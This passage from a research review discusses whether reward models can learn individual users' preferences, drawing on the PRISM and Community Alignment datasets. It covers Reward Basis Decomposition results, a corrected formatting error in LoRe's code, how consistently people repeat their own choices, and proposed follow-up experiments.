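*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations that 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries held with 21 language models in late 2023. The researchers asked each person to hold two conversations about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial. Participants wrote an opening message, then rated up to four answers from different models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The top-rated model continued the conversation, offering two answers at each turn. These later answers were more alike than the opening ones, and their ratings were closer together.

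Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) built the Community Alignment dataset to address that similarity. As *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* points out, someone who would like a religious reply to a message about grief can't choose one if no model offers it. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values. Asking the model to write four answers with diverse values raised the share to 60%. They used this method to collect choices from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

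| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons in languages other than English | 1% | 66% |
| Prompts that at least 10 people answered | None | 2,582 |

Here, a comparison means one choice from a set of answers. Choosing one answer out of four gives three pairs, each with the chosen answer and a rejected one.

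### A shared part and a personal part

Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition to measure how much a reward model gains from knowing whose choice it is predicting. It keeps LoRe's weighted sum of learned directions but splits each user's weights in two:

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar{w} + \delta_u).$$

As in LoRe, $e(x,y)$ is a pretrained reward model's list of 4,096 numbers for an answer, and $V$ contains the learned directions. All users share the population part $\bar{w}$, and each user $u$ has a personal part $\delta_u$. Unlike LoRe's weights, the numbers in $\delta_u$ can be negative, so a single direction can represent people with opposite tastes. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero after training leaves one reward model for the whole population, so the change in accuracy shows how much the personal parts contributed.

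On Community Alignment, the personal parts contributed nothing measurable. Eldagla and colleagues used 200 people with a median of 225 pairs each. The pretrained reward model predicted 64% of held-out choices, and Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 67%. The personal parts lowered accuracy by 0.07 percentage points. The result was the same without the penalty that keeps them small, and when the test included only the 37 people with at least 250 pairs.

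The method didn't help with new users either. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the directions and the population part to data from 140 people, then learned only a personal part for each of the other 60. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly.

| Pairs from each new user | Shared direction only | With a personal part | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6 | 65.4 | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
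| 10 | 66.6 | 65.5 | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6 | 66.3 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

With so few pairs, the personal part apparently fits noise. In PRISM too, a person's own direction predicted their choices no better than that of another person chosen at random.

### What the controls show

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether their method could detect personal differences, since finding none could just mean the method had missed them. They created 60 artificial users who each liked some qualities in an answer and disliked others, and who all judged the same pool of 1,200 answers. In one run, a single shared direction predicted 52% of choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction predicted their choices better than another user's direction did, by 40 percentage points.

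They also planted a difference in PRISM itself by splitting its users into two groups with opposite tastes along one direction and adding a matching signal to the real answers' embeddings. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. PRISM's small amount of data per person is therefore enough to reveal some kinds of difference.

But this planted difference was easy to find. The two groups had exactly opposite tastes, so the method could pool evidence across hundreds of people. The signal was also strong. It lay along one direction out of 4,096, yet it was half as long as the typical difference between two answers across all of them. Eldagla and colleagues tested no weaker signal, apart from no signal at all. Both controls planted differences as straight directions in the embedding that the method uses, so they can't show whether it would detect real differences that take another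 form, as Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge.

### The correction to LoRe's accuracy

These results conflict with the published figures for LoRe. Bose and colleagues reported that it predicted 71.0% of choices on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a single model trained on everyone's choices, although they had only about four examples per user.

After corresponding with them, Eldagla and colleagues attribute the high figures to an error in preparing the data. The released code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, which put brackets and quotation marks around the rejected answers. A model could therefore tell the two apart by their formatting, in both the training and test data. Once both answers had the same format, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, roughly the same as the pretrained reward model. Eldagla and colleagues also fixed a second error: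 the code pulled the learned directions towards an internal layer of the network instead of its scoring layer.

The error doesn't fully explain the published table. The released code gave 98%, not the published 71.0%, and a model trained on everyone's choices should have been able to detect the brackets too. Still, LoRe's lead on PRISM is no longer good evidence that a person's taste can be learned from a few choices. On Community Alignment, the corrected LoRe scored about three points below the pretrained model. It correctly predicted 99.5% of its training choices but only 61% of new ones, which suggests that it had memorized the training choices.

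### How often people repeat a choice

People don't always make the same choice twice, which limits how well any model can predict their preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

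Suppose a person has a favourite in every pair but picks it only with probability $p$ on any occasion. She repeats her choice if she picks the favourite both times or neither time:

$$\text{repeat rate} = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

A repeat rate of 0.68 gives $p = 0.8$, so even a perfect model of her taste would predict only 80% of her choices. The limit is lower if some choices are certain and the rest are coin tosses. If 36% are certain, the repeat rate is again 0.68, but no model can predict more than 68% of her choices.

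If these figures applied to Community Alignment, where the shared direction already predicts 67%, a better model could gain 1 to 13 percentage points. This range is very rough because it is based on so few people. The repeat rate may also be too low, because participants could answer "about the same" the second time, which probably counted as a change.

People's stated preferences look steadier. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years and showed them the instructions for an AI model that they had written in 2023. Of these participants, 92% agreed that the instructions still reflected their preferences. This somewhat overstates the stability, because approving an old statement is easier than writing the same one again. Still, the result is a reason to ask users what they want before trying to infer it from their choices.

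### Gains for real users

The same experiment gives the best evidence that users' choices are partly personal. Participants talked to four models without knowing which was which: an ordinary Llama model, one fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM choices, one fine-tuned with an embedding for each user, and one prompted with a written description of the user.

| Model | Share of first answers chosen as favourite | Rating compared with the ordinary model (0–100 scale) |
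|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with user embeddings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Written description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on everyone's choices. Embeddings raised ratings by about 1.5 points, a statistically significant gain, but didn't significantly change which model people ranked first after a full conversation. The written descriptions did badly largely because they led to shorter answers, so this isn't a fair test of written profiles.

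The embeddings came from choices made two years earlier, so any benefit from using a participant's own embedding must reflect lasting tastes. However, Kirk and colleagues didn't test a model that used another participant's embedding. The 1.5-point difference could therefore come from the training method instead of anything about the individual.

Other gains are similarly small. Bose and colleagues also tested LoRe on 40 people hired to compare summaries of Reddit posts. With 150 training examples from each person in the training group, LoRe predicted 66.5% of choices, compared with 63.7% for a shared model. Eldagla and colleagues did not rerun this test, so it is unclear whether the formatting error affected it. *P-GenRM* (2026) beat the best earlier result on Ryan and colleagues' benchmark by an average of 2 to 3 points, but a model could achieve that by judging answers better in general,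 without learning much about individuals.

Prediction accuracy may also be the wrong measure. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) found that a method's accuracy was only weakly correlated with how well it guided a language model (rank correlations of 0.08 to 0.31). Methods 20 points apart in accuracy could produce nearly identical behaviour. A small gain in prediction accuracy could therefore still come with a useful gain in the answers, though it is no reason to expect one.

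### Why the personal part might be empty

One explanation is that people want much the same thing on these prompts. When Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment annotators into two halves, a shared direction learned from one half predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own direction did (67.0% against 67.2%). But they used only the English comparisons, about a third of the dataset, which probably removed many of the cultural differences the dataset was built to capture.

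Zhang and colleagues' survey of 15,000 people suggests that people's preferences differ more when the answers they choose from differ more. Participants chose among two answers written to favour opposite values, one written to be balanced, and a default answer. Every country had many people on each side of both axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. Some of that spread must be chance, because each person saw only about seven questions per axis. If people picked among the three written answers at random, their average scores would still have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

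A lack of variety also makes an unusual user harder to learn about. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) proves that a system with shared directions learns efficiently only if its users' weights cover every direction that could change which answer is best. Otherwise, the total loss from poor recommendations keeps growing as the system runs, instead of staying bounded. So if nobody else in the data differs over legal caution, the system has trouble learning the direction it needs for Hanne.

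Answer quality may also mask the differences, since a traditionalist and a secularist will both reject a vague or wrong answer. The shared direction in Community Alignment aligned most closely with confidence, helpfulness and fluency, and no more than chance with a direction for "values". In PRISM-X, every extra 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. Conversations with specific, concrete answers still got higher ratings than those with generic ones after Kirk and colleagues controlled for length. Ma and colleagues likewise suspect that models could often guess which answer met a user's personal criteria because those criteria overlap with general quality.

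Masking probably isn't the full explanation. Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five language models disagreed strongly, which should have removed most pairs in which one answer was obviously better. A shared reward model still predicted users' choices better than the personalized methods they tested. But models can disagree about a pair on which people would agree, so some masking may remain.

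Finally, the format may be unable to represent the differences between users. The reward model was pretrained to predict what people in general prefer, so its 4,096 numbers may leave out much of what distinguishes one person from another. A person's choices can also be stable without following a pattern that weights could represent. For example, Hanne might always pick the answer that mentions her home town, but knowing this would help predict few of her other choices.

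To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to measure how often people repeat their own choices and how often they agree with one another on the same pairs of answers. They can measure agreement between people using Community Alignment's 2,582 shared prompts, but to measure consistency they need to ask the same people to choose again some weeks later. Half the pairs should be ordinary chatbot answers. In the other half, the two answers should be equally accurate, long and well written, and differ only in the value they favour.

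| Explanation | Ordinary answers | Answers of equal quality |
|---|---|---|
| People want much the same thing | People agree with others almost as often as with themselves | The same |
| Quality masks the differences | People agree with others almost as often as with themselves | People agree with themselves much more often, and personal weights predict their choices |
| The format can't hold the differences | People agree with themselves much more often | The same, but personal weights don't help and a more flexible model does |

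If people seldom made the same choice again, even between answers of equal quality, no format could predict their choices well. Asking Hanne what she wants and why would then be more useful than keeping a longer record of her single choices.
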